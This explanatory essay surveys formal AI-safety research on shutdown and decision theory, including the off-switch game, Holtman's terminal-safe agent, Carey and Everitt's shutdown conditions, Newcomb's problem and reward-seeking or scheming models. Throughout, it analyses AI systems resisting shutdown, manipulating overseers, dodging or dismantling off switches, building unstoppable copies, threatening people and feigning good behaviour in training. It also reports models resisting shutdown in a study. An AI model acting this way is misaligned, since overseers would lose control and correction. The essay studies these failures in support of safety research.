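Deferring is best because the person blocks the plan exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person is rational, the robot never loses by deferring, and it gains if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Its gain over the next best move is the smaller of the expected benefit from good plans (here 0.6) and the expected harm from bad ones (here 0.4).

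Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e, or 0.6 − e. Acting is still worth 0.2, so the robot defers only while e is below 0.4. If the robot is instead certain that the plan is worth +1, acting is worth 1 and deferring is worth 1 − e, so deferring is never better than acting and equals it only if the person never makes the wrong choice.

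More generally, a robot that thinks the plan is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, prefers to defer only if the person's error rate e is less than 1 − p, the error rate the robot expects if it acts alone. At 90% confidence, the person's error rate has to be below 10%, and at 99% it has to be below 1%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model of error, in which people are more likely to choose wrongly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

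σ² × (how strongly the person's choice tracks the plan's value) − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, and the second grows with its confidence that the plan is good or bad. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

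The original paper illustrated the game with a tree of moves. A causal graph would add an arrow from the plan's value to the person's choice. Without that arrow, the person would switch the robot off at random, and waiting would never be better than the best of the other two moves. With e at one half, for instance, waiting is worth only 0.1. The graph therefore identifies the assumption that the argument needs, but the threshold of 0.4 comes from the algebra.

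### When the machine is wrong about people

Everyone in this dispute can accept the theorem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought a robot should sometimes overrule people, and gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. They also warned designers against making a machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants. This would strengthen its reasons to defer but make it less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from.

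The critics worried about a robot that is confident and wrong. Suppose the robot is certain that its plan is worth +1, when the plan really has a 0.6 probability of being worth +1 and is otherwise worth −1. Suppose also that the person judges the plan wrongly 10% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 1 and deferring to the person is worth 0.9, so it acts. The person gets 0.2 on average, but would have got 0.5 if the robot had deferred.

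*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) builds a case of this kind around a programming error. CIRL, in which a machine learns a person's goals by watching them, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In the example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. The action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In one case out of ten, the programmers got a sign wrong and the machine uses 2 + 52θ instead.

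The faulty machine thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, depending on θ. Both values are better than the safe alternative, so nothing the person says about θ can change its decision. In 5% of cases the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, which the other cases can't make up because none is worth more than 2. An off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because the machine is sure that continuing is worth more than the 0 it would get from shutting down.

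Carey then supposed that the programmers hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown order. The person can now ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine does something else. This yields 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the tenth, an average of 0.9. But the loss returns if the faulty machine can find a way to avoid the switch. Compensating the machine so that it is indifferent to shutdown works if avoiding the switch leaves it worse off, but fails if it gains even slightly, for example by reusing the switch's parts.

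Carey argued that people need a shutdown button for cases where everything else has gone wrong. The off-switch theorem assumes that the machine's beliefs about human preferences are correct, but designers who could guarantee that would hardly need a button. Carey thought it more realistic to rely on one small, verified component than on a complete set of correct beliefs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, which he calls the problem of "fully updated deference", applies even without such a programming error. An uncertain machine has a reason to consult people only until it has learned all it expects to learn from them. If its way of learning values was flawed from the start, more evidence will not necessarily correct the machine.

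Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already acknowledged a related limit before Carey's paper. In their game the person is the robot's only source of information, and they noted that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, investigate and then decide. If the robot in the first example could investigate on its own with a 5% error rate, it would expect 0.55 from doing so, compared with 0.5 from deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time. They had also listed errors in the robot's model as future work.

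Later researchers have mostly accepted these limits. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites Carey for the point that a machine may resist correction if its uncertainty is badly specified. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites both Carey and the article on fully updated deference, and extends the game to players who know different things. In that version, a machine that shares a person's goals may still resist shutdown because it knows something the person does not. In the simple arithmetic, a sensible person who lacks a crucial fact is as unreliable as a careless one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also treats deference as depending on the machine's calibration and its other sources of information.

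The dispute is therefore now about how often people err, how confident the machine will become, and whether the possibilities it considers include the truth. This shift came mostly from algebra rather than diagrams. A causal graph of Carey's example would have the same arrows whether or not the machine was faulty, because the fault is a wrong sign in the reward formula, which the arrows do not show.

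### Holtman's one diagram, then two

Koen Holtman, an independent researcher, ran into this limitation when he tried to draw his own safety mechanism. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes a machine with an input terminal through which people can replace its reward function or tell it to stop. An ordinary machine would have a reason to interfere with the terminal. Holtman's machine receives a compensating reward whenever the reward function changes, equal to the future reward it expected under the old function minus what it expects under the new one. For example, if an update would reduce its expected total from 100 to 40, it receives 60, so it has nothing to gain by preventing the update.

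He tested this in a simulated car factory. The machine starts with a reward function that gives twice as much reward for a petrol car as for an electric one. After six steps, people decide they want electric cars and update the function, but the machine can delay the update by building fewer cars and spending the resources on lobbying. A machine without the compensation lobbied in most of the simulations, and when its lobbying was effective enough, the update never happened. The machine with the compensation never lobbied and switched to electric cars on time.

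Holtman then drew a CID with variables for the terminal, the rest of the world, the machine's actions and its rewards. The diagram fitted the safe machine, but he reported that it "also perfectly models" the baseline machine. The two machines differ only in the formula that computes the reward, and both formulas have the same inputs, so a reader could not tell from the arrows which machine would lobby. Charlie Steiner's objection about the contents of the boxes applies here.

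Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, solved the problem by drawing two diagrams for each machine. The first shows the "learning world", where the machine acts, records the results and learns from that record to predict what its actions will do. The second shows the "planning world", a model inside the machine that uses these predictions and contains the decisions and rewards. The machine works out the best action in the planning world and then performs it in the learning world.

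The designer can deliberately make the planning world inaccurate. In an accurate version, an arrow runs from the terminal's signal at each future step to the reward for that step. Suppose the machine can either make ten paperclips or type in a new reward function that gives an enormous reward whatever happens. Typing gives no reward now but far more later, so the machine takes over the terminal. Holtman redrew the arrows so that the current signal determines the reward at every step. Typing in a new function then has no effect on any reward in the plan, so the machine makes paperclips.

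This is close to the remedy for reward tampering in which an agent scores all its simulated futures with its current reward function. The real terminal still works because the machine rereads it before each new plan. Holtman treated a stop button similarly. Pressing it stops the machine in the learning world but has no effect in the planning world, so the machine has no direct reason to guard it.

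The input-terminal machine of 2021 behaves exactly like the one of 2020. Holtman had needed dense proofs to establish some of its safety properties, and the second diagram makes them visible as missing paths. This is a real gain in clarity, but the drawing did not make the machine any safer. Holtman listed several ways in which it could still fail:

- It might dismantle the terminal for spare parts.
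- It might threaten people to make them help with its task, and block the stop button first so that the threat is credible.
- It might build a second machine that has no stop button.

Planning in a false world also has drawbacks. In one of the 2020 simulations, the machine stopped production just before the switch to electric cars to build new equipment for making petrol cars, and never used the equipment. Holtman called this "bureaucratic blindness" and compared it to civil servants who keep applying a policy until the day it changes, even if they know it is failing. He considered the blindness useful because it keeps the people at the terminal in control.

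There is little sign that others adopted the pair of diagrams. Holtman presented them in *Counterfactual Planning* (2021), a series of five posts on the Alignment Forum. Two of the posts have no comments, and the only one with more than four is a survey of what people mean by corrigibility. The best-known later work on shutdown in CIDs cites an earlier paper by Holtman on corrigibility but uses a notation of its own. Low uptake does not show that anyone found a fault in the method. Holtman's account suggests that the notation was hard to arrive at, since he tried and abandoned several others.

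### Three conditions for a safe shutdown

That later work is by Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*. They defined a family of CIDs that Carey later called shutdown games, each containing the path

first decision → human's request → second decision → shutdown → human's utility

Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. With its first decision it can steer the conversation so that the user doesn't ask it to stop. With its second it can ignore a request to stop, for instance by opening a new chat window. Carey and Everitt asked what would guarantee that the user is no worse off on average than some neutral level, which they set at zero. They gave three conditions:

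- *Obedience*: if the human requests shutdown, the system shuts down with certainty. In symbols, P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1.
- *Vigilance*: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they can see, letting the system continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down. The human may also request it at other times.
- *Caution*: shutting the system down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least zero.

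The proof has two cases, depending on what the human sees. If continuing looks worse than shutdown, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient system complies, so the human gets the value of shutdown. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good. In both cases the human expects at least the value of shutdown, which caution ensures is at least zero on average.

A made-up example shows why all three are necessary. Suppose the system is equally likely to look good or bad to the human. If it looks good, continuing is worth +3 and shutdown +1. If it looks bad, continuing is worth −5 and shutdown −1. Shutdown is worth zero on average, so the system is cautious.

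| What happens | Looks good | Looks bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| The system ignores the request | +3 | −5 | −1 |
| The human misses the warning | +3 | −5 | −1 |
| The system has made shutdown cost 6 | +3 | −5 | −1 |

In the last row, the human is vigilant and the system is obedient, but the system has made itself indispensable. Continuing has a value of −5 and shutting down has a value of −6, so the human never asks the system to shut down.

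The guarantee holds only on average, so an overseer can still get a bad outcome in a particular case. It also allows some manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, a system might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would let it continue because the overall effect was good.

The CID was mainly useful for defining terms. The off-switch game treats agreeing to switch off and being off as the same thing. Carey and Everitt used separate variables for the decision to obey and the shutdown itself, so they could represent a system that is willing to stop but has already built copies that will keep running. Because their definition of obedience uses the "do" operator, it also covers requests the human would never make. With these definitions, the proof only requires comparing averages.

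Alexander Turner had suggested that people want corrigible systems because such systems would not obstruct them if their goals changed, and Michael Dennis had suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve this. Carey and Everitt used the framework to prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if the human does at least as well as they would under shutdown, for every change in their values and behaviour that preserves vigilance. This partly confirms Dennis's conjecture, because it shows that obedience and vigilance are necessary but caution is not.

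A system can know what people want and still fail this test. Carey and Everitt imagined a chatbot that manipulates the user's request, works out what the user really wants, and does the opposite of what the user asks. It shuts down whenever it should, but if the user's values changed and they simply wanted the chatbot to obey, they would be worse off than if it had shut down.

### How earlier designs fail the conditions

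Utility indifference, the method of compensating a system for shutdown, can fail on both obedience and vigilance. The system makes its first decision as if no shutdown request will come, so it may build other systems that nobody can stop, and then be unable to obey. It may also manipulate the human, as in Carey and Everitt's counterexample, where manipulation brings the system extra reward and can stop the human from asking for shutdown when they want it. The human's average utility in that example is −1/4, compared with zero for shutdown.

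In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a later version, causal indifference, which makes the system plan for both possible instructions while ignoring its own influence on which one it gets. The system avoids building unstoppable helpers because it has to be ready to shut down. But it manipulates the human in the same counterexample, so it fails on vigilance. In graphical terms, both methods remove the path from the first decision through the request to the system's reward. The system then has no instrumental control incentive on the request, but it can still change the request as a side effect of other actions. Neither method ensures caution, which Carey and Everitt had to assume separately.

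CIRL can fail on obedience because the system follows its own estimate of what the human wants. In one counterexample, the human has one of three preferences, and manipulation makes them predictably report the wrong one. The system benefits from manipulating the human, so it does this and then corrects for the error. But some people are immune to the manipulation and report accurately. If the system is wrong about which kind of person it has, the average outcome is −2/3. A system that left the person alone and followed their instructions would achieve +2/3 with either kind. This is Carey's earlier objection about wrong beliefs, now expressed as a violation of a defined condition.

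Carey and Everitt proposed an algorithm that maximises reward subject to all three conditions. The algorithm works by definition whenever some policy meets the conditions, but vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of the human's true utility function. They acknowledged that designers who knew this function could build a system to maximise it, and would have much less need for a shutdown instruction. They suggested approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human to help with vigilance, and penalising large or irreversible effects to help with caution. It is unclear whether these approximations are close enough, because the guarantee requires vigilance with probability one.

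### Shutdown proposals in 2025 and 2026

Few recent proposals are designed to meet the three conditions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) cites them as "further desiderata", but evaluates its method mainly against the older list from Soares and colleagues. It also objects that the off-switch game assumes a system already trying to maximise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to build. Its own method is meant to work with any goal.

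The philosopher Elliott Thornley requires an agent to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, and not to try to prevent or cause the pressing. The first requirement resembles obedience. The second differs from vigilance because it concerns what the agent tries to do, not whether the human asks for shutdown when they should. An agent could meet the second requirement even if its overseer failed to notice a disaster, as long as the agent didn't try to cause that failure. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long, so that they have no preference about when they are shut down. This doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about human values or the human to be vigilant.

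*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) revises the definitions of Soares and Thornley. It replaces the button with any request to shut down, and drops the ban on causing such requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) goes further and gives the system shutdown as a goal. Its informal safety proof assumes that a system would become able to break out of an inner enclosure and press its own shutdown button before it became dangerous, and that developers would then stop building stronger systems. These papers disagree about what a shutdown mechanism is for, and Carey and Everitt's conditions do not settle that disagreement.

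Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) is closer to the original game. It adapts the version in which the human and the machine know different things, and keeps the choice between acting, waiting and switching off. But it does not require the machine to be uncertain about human preferences, which was the idea that made the game famous. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) explains, Nayebi instead ranks several utilities in strict order of priority and derives corrigibility from the ranking.

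Other researchers have begun to test existing systems. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes how to turn any record of an AI agent's actions into a shutdown test. It cites a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which some leading language models resisted shutdown because they had unfinished tasks. That result does not refute the off-switch theorem, since there is no reason to think these models were maximising a person's utility while unsure what it was.

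## Newcomb's problem drawn as a causal graph

The arguments about shutdown assume that a machine takes whichever action has the highest expected utility. Since Robert Nozick published a puzzle called Newcomb's problem in 1969, philosophers have disagreed about how to calculate expected utility when somebody has already predicted the action. Some alignment researchers have joined the debate, partly because AI systems may often face accurate predictors, since other agents can copy or inspect their code.

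In Newcomb's problem, an open box contains $1,000 and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player can take either the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the closed box if she expected the player to one-box, and left it empty otherwise. Nothing the player does now can change what is in the box.

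Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that would be the best news. If we learn that the player one-boxed, we should expect winnings of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If we learn that the player two-boxed, we should expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing.

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action only by its effects. If the closed box is full with probability p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever p is.

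The two theories disagree even when the predictor is barely better than chance. EDT recommends one-boxing whenever her accuracy is above 50.05%, while CDT recommends two-boxing even if she never makes a mistake. One-boxers object that two-boxers tend to end up with less money, and two-boxers usually reply that the predictor rewards irrational people.

### Observing the choice or setting it

The ordinary causal graph explains the predictor's success by a common cause, the player's predisposition:

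choice ← predisposition → prediction → closed box

The choice and the closed box both have arrows into the winnings. EDT treats the choice as an observation, so one-boxing is evidence of a one-boxing predisposition and therefore of a full box. CDT treats the choice as set from outside the graph, which erases the arrow from the predisposition to the choice and leaves the probability of a full box unchanged.

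Glymour and Meek (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, used such graphs to argue that much of the debate was "misplaced". They thought both sides could follow the same rule of maximising expected utility given one's own action. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, explains that players who follow this rule will two-box if they think of themselves as intervening on the graph, and one-box if they don't. The two camps would then disagree about what happens when someone makes a decision, not about what is rational. Stern argued that neither CDT nor EDT gives the right answer in every case, and that players may be unsure whether they are intervening.

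The predictor is right 99% of the time about people who stand in front of the boxes and think, so as a matter of fact, thinking does not seem to break the link between predisposition and choice. Causal theorists have never denied her record, but they say that these are the wrong probabilities to use when deliberating, as the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2012) notes in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, objects to the causal theorists' position that the theory of causal graphs may give players no reason to ignore what their interventions indicate about things they don't cause.

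### Spohn's graph

Spohn had been an "ardent two-boxer" since 1976, but the complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality had come to sound self-pitying to him. He kept CDT but changed the graph. Most graphs of the problem have one variable for the player's choice. Spohn used one for the decision, meaning the player's whole state of mind, including the intention to act, and another for the act it causes.

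Ellery Eells had made the same distinction in 1982, and had assumed that some unknown factor X lies behind both the decision and the prediction:

act ← decision ← X → prediction

Players know what they have decided. The decision is in the middle of a chain, so knowing it blocks the path from the act to the prediction. The act then carries no further news about the closed box, and two-boxing is best. Spohn suggested that the common cause might be the decision itself:

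act ← decision → prediction

In this graph, deciding to one-box causes the predictor to fill the box, so a causal decision theorist should one-box. This involves no backward causation, because the decision comes before both the prediction and the act.

Spohn found this easier to accept in another puzzle. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make them ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the money doesn't depend on whether they drink. People who leave the decision until noon will have no reason to drink, so they can't honestly form the intention. Those who firmly decide before midnight get the money, and then drink without reconsidering.

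Newcomb's problem is harder to fit to this graph because the player may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has acted. Spohn answered that rational players were committed to one-boxing all along and discover this when they deliberate. He compared this commitment to the belief that no polar bears live in Africa, which people hold without ever having considered the question. He conceded that this answer might be the weak part of his account.

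The two graphs show that a causal theorist must believe the decision existed before the prediction in order to one-box. Two-boxers who think they decide in front of the boxes can reject this belief and keep Eells's graph. Spohn publicly changed his answer, but he says his doubts about two-boxing came before he drew the new graph.

### Setting the output of a function

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a theory that recommends one-boxing without the mistakes they saw in EDT. Their standard example of such a mistake is the smoking lesion. Smoking is harmless in this example, but a lesion both makes people love smoking and causes a fatal cancer. The cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the player, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. The simplest form of EDT recommends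 not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. CDT recommends smoking. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued that nobody can consistently both one-box and smoke.

Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, had already extended causal networks to represent the decision-maker as a computation. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, developed the idea further. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a good predictor has an accurate model of the player, so the model and the player give the same answer to the question of how many boxes to take. Functional decision theory (FDT) tells players to choose as if they were setting the output of the function that both compute:

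act ← output of decision function → prediction

If the function's output is "one box", the closed box is full with probability 0.99 and the player expects $990,000. If it is "two boxes", the player expects $11,000. EDT and FDT agree on these figures but disagree about the smoking lesion problem. A lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so the graph has no arrow from the function's output to the lesion, and FDT recommends smoking.

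This graph has the same arrows as Spohn's, but its top node is the output of a mathematical function instead of a decision. A decision is an event, so it has to happen before the prediction to influence it. A function's output has no date, so it doesn't matter that the predictor has gone. However, a function has only one output for a given input, so to consider the other option, the player has to suppose something mathematically false, like 6288 + 1048 being 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that nobody knows how to work out from observation and experiment which things depend on a function's output, and called this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

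### A node for every rule

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, put all three theories on one graph. In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines the variable's table of probabilities given its other parents. The mechanism of a choice is the player's decision rule. Newcomb's problem contains two paths from the rule to the winnings:

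rule → choice → winnings

rule → predictor's method → prediction → winnings

The graph no longer needs a predisposition, since the rule explains why the choice and the prediction agree. The theories differ in what they do to the graph:

- *EDT* calculates E[winnings | choice]. The choice is evidence about the rule, and so about the prediction, and EDT recommends one-boxing.
- *CDT* calculates E[winnings | do(choice)]. This erases the arrow from the rule to the choice, so the choice carries no news about the prediction, and CDT recommends two-boxing.
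- *FDT* calculates E[winnings | do(rule)]. Setting the rule changes the winnings along both paths, and FDT recommends one-boxing.

Another difference appears if both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box if she expects the player to one-box on seeing it full. Under both CDT and EDT, a player who sees the million should also take the extra $1,000, since the choice gives no further evidence about what the box contains. But players who would do this usually find the box empty and win $11,000 on average, while players who would leave the $1,000 win an average of $990,010. FDT recommends leaving it because it evaluates the player's whole decision rule without conditioning on what the player sees. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory with this property "updateless".

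The third case is a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who runs identical code. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. On a physical view of causation, the shared code is a common cause of both players' rules, and changing one player's rule leaves the twin's unchanged. On FDT's "logical" view, changing the rule means changing what the code does wherever it runs, so an arrow runs from the player's rule to the twin's.

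Varying these features independently gives six theories:

| Theory | What the player does to the graph | Closed box | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Observes the choice | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Sets the choice | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Sets the choice, logical graph | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Observes the rule | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
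| Updateless CDT | Sets the rule | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| FDT | Sets the rule, logical graph | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

MacDermott and colleagues claim that the graphs clarify what FDT consists of, not which theory is right. They describe FDT as updatelessness combined with a different notion of causation, and the table supports this. Updateless CDT gives the same answers as FDT for both versions of Newcomb's problem using only physical causation, so logical causation changes the answer only against the twin. The classification also produced updateful FDT, which, as far as they knew, nobody had described before.

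MacDermott and colleagues also used the graphs to show which puzzles make sense. Suppose the transparent box is full if and only if the predictor expects the player to one-box. A player who one-boxes exactly when the box is empty would make every prediction wrong, which contradicts the claim that the predictor is reliable. The graph of this puzzle would contain a loop, because the prediction would depend on the choice and the choice on the prediction. They recommend drawing predictions as dependent on the player's rule for choosing, which removes the loop. Other writers had already avoided the contradiction in particular cases, but the graph gives a general way to do so.

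### What the common graph leaves open

A two-boxer can accept every arrow in the mechanised graph of the original problem. The remaining disagreement with one-boxers is about which node a person sets by choosing. With the same arrows and prizes, two-boxing is $1,000 better if the person sets the choice, and one-boxing is $979,000 better if the person sets the rule. An early post on the discussion website LessWrong, *Decision theory*, made a similar point about Pearl's graphs, which it said left at least three plausible ways to model someone making a choice.

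Experiments would not settle this disagreement. MacDermott and colleagues describe how to collect the data that CDT and updateless CDT need, but add that nobody yet knows how to do the same for FDT, even in principle. For CDT, an experimenter would tell players at random which boxes to take, in a way the predictor could not foresee. Players told to take both boxes would win $1,000 more on average. For updateless CDT, the experimenter would assign each player a rule at random before the predictor studied them, and players with a one-boxing rule would win far more. Both camps can predict both results, but they disagree about which experiment resembles the position of someone standing in front of the boxes.

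The dispute has therefore moved to a question that neither side knows how to investigate. Spohn's difficulty also arises again, because a two-boxer will say that whatever rule the predictor studied was already in place before the player began to choose. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT in practice, since it needs only observational data. This supports using simpler tools if one already likes FDT's answers, but it doesn't give a two-boxer a reason to one-box.

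### Whether to ignore what one can see

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it. He published his main criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), and some of them concern updatelessness. In one example, a blackmailer will ruin you unless you make a one-time payment of $1. FDT advises you not to pay, because blackmailers who can predict people's behaviour tend to leave non-payers alone. Schwarz called this advice insane, since you are already being blackmailed, but admitted that neither side could prove its judgement "from neutral premises".

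William MacAskill gave a more extreme example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). A player must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the player to death if they take it, while taking the right box, which is empty, costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases puts a bomb in the left box only if she expects the player to take the right one, and she has left a note saying that she expected this. FDT recommends taking the left box.

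FDT's defenders replied in the comments that a policy should be judged by its expected results before the prediction is made. Players who would go left even on seeing the bomb almost never see one, and they save $100. By that standard, going left is better unless burning to death is as bad as losing $100 trillion trillion. One commenter compared MacAskill's objection to mocking people for boarding a plane that later crashed, though those passengers didn't know about the crash in advance and this player can see the bomb. MacAskill thinks that under any acceptable theory, people who are certain of the outcomes should choose the best one. FDT's defenders reject that principle.

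Yudkowsky and Soares argued that FDT earns at least as much as its rivals in every "fair" problem, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves. Schwarz replied that causal theorists would not count Newcomb's problem as fair, because the winnings also depend on what is in the box. He also described a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who thinks his father followed FDT when facing the same choice. Under FDT, the man should have children, because if FDT recommended against it, his father might not have had him. Schwarz argued that in this case people who follow FDT have much worse lives than people who follow CDT.

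A reader objected that the situations in which FDT does worse are either impossible or rare. Schwarz agreed that purely selfish people who follow FDT often do better on average than those who follow CDT. He preferred to test theories on a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them, but said he couldn't prove that this was the better test. The two sides largely agree on who would end up richer, but disagree about whether that is the right measure of a rational choice.

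### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Schwarz also criticizes the top node in FDT's graph. Supposing a mathematical falsehood, such as that there is a largest prime number, leads to a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. If the decision function actually outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "two boxes" would imply both that the closed box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

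To avoid this, FDT needs a rule for what else would change if the function gave a different answer in this problem. Schwarz asked whether its answers in other problems would stay the same. If they wouldn't, FDT might recommend an action in this problem because of the advantages of a different action in another.

Yudkowsky and Soares described the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical", noting that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved statements that may turn out to be false. Some defenders of FDT add that CDT also requires considering impossible situations. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) answers that CDT does not hold the initial conditions of the world fixed, so it never requires imagining that they determine one act while the agent performs another.

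Schwarz also asked why players could not suppose that they are the kind of agent who one-boxes, which may be untrue but is not impossible. Updateless CDT does something close to this when it sets the player's rule in a physical graph. It recommends one-boxing without supposing anything impossible, but it still recommends defecting against the twin.

### Which systems compute the same function

MacAskill's deepest objection is that nothing determines which systems compute the same function. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. If the foreign minus sign means "negative", they compute different functions. If it means "positive", they compute the same function and write the answers differently. MacAskill sees no further fact about which description is correct. FDT would then recommend one-boxing or two-boxing depending on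 how someone interpreted the predictor's simulation. If any matching pattern counts, part of the US economy might happen to compute the player's decision function too, and the player would have to consider how the economy would change.

One commenter replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a fixed translation turns one's answers into the other's, and that this is enough. The player and the simulation also differ in weight and power consumption, but neither difference affects the prizes. This is a good answer when the predictor runs a simulation, because she must translate its output into a decision about whether to fill the box, and that translation is the one that matters to the player.

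The graph helps less when the predictor doesn't simulate anyone. MacAskill imagined a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Several commenters accepted that FDT recommends two-boxing there and thought this was right, since nobody can change their nationality by choosing. Abram Demski, who defended FDT at length, was less sure. Suppose one Scot in ten grew up with a fairy tale that influences how they choose. If one of them chose differently, that might mean the others would too, and the prediction might then depend slightly on the player's decision function.

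MacAskill also objected that FDT's recommendation would change suddenly if one gradually turned a lesion into a predictor. Commenters replied that any theory's recommendation changes suddenly when one option overtakes another. This reply works if dependence on a function comes in degrees, but nobody has said how to measure those degrees.

Demski called the lack of an account of these dependencies "a big challenge for FDT", and agreed that a successful account must not let irrelevant things like the economy change along with the player's choice. He argued that anyone who thinks minds are computations already needs facts about which computations are taking place, and that CDT also takes its causal graph as given. He also argued that CDT faces the same difficulty because "physics is math", but withdrew this argument after another commenter replied that one can change the state of a physical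 system and calculate what follows without supposing any false mathematics. The commenter made this objection in words rather than with a diagram, and Demski continued to support FDT.

MacAskill proposed judging acts and people separately. Defecting against a twin may be the right act, even though the right kind of person to be is one who cooperates. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) likewise suggests that the LessWrong writers and academic philosophers have different aims. It says the debate has "landed at an impasse", with neither side willing to give up its intuitions.

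## Whether reinforcement learning produces AI that seeks reward

Decision theories specify how an agent should pursue a goal it already has, and a CID marks one variable as the agent's utility. Neither explains what goal, if any, an AI system acquires in training. That goal may not be the reward the designers used, as readers told Everitt and his co-authors in 2019.

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever in a model led to high reward. Some researchers expect capable models trained this way to pursue reward itself. Such a model would work out what its scoring system favours and do that, even if its designers wanted something else. Alexander Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against this view. It argues that reward shapes habits that each apply in certain contexts, and that a model can have these habits without any concept of reward. Other researchers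 think training could leave a model with almost any long-term goal. Such a model, called a schemer, would perform well in training so that it would be deployed with its goal intact.

A high score in training fits all three predictions. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the predictions on one causal graph in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). Mallen wrote the post, basing it on a graph Shlegeris had drawn in an early conversation.

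### From an action to influence in deployment

The graph is about "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside a model that affect its actions. One pattern, borrowed from Turner, reaches for rubbish whenever rubbish comes into view. Training makes some patterns more influential and others less so, and Mallen wanted to know which patterns act in ways that increase their own influence. His example is a model that is learning to write code. A pattern's effects run along these paths:

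actions → test results → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power → paperclips

actions → reward model's score → reward

- *Actions* are what the model does in a training episode while the pattern is steering it.
- *Test results* and the *reward model's score* are the two things that count towards the grade. Some tests may contain mistakes, so passing every test isn't the same as writing good code.
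- *Reward* is the number of tests passed plus the reward model's score.
- *Influence in deployment* is how far the pattern controls the model once people put it to work. Reward affects it because training reinforces actions in proportion to their reward, which strengthens the patterns that favoured those actions.
- *Long-term power* and *paperclips* stand for what a pattern could achieve with that influence. Paperclips are a stock example of an arbitrary goal.

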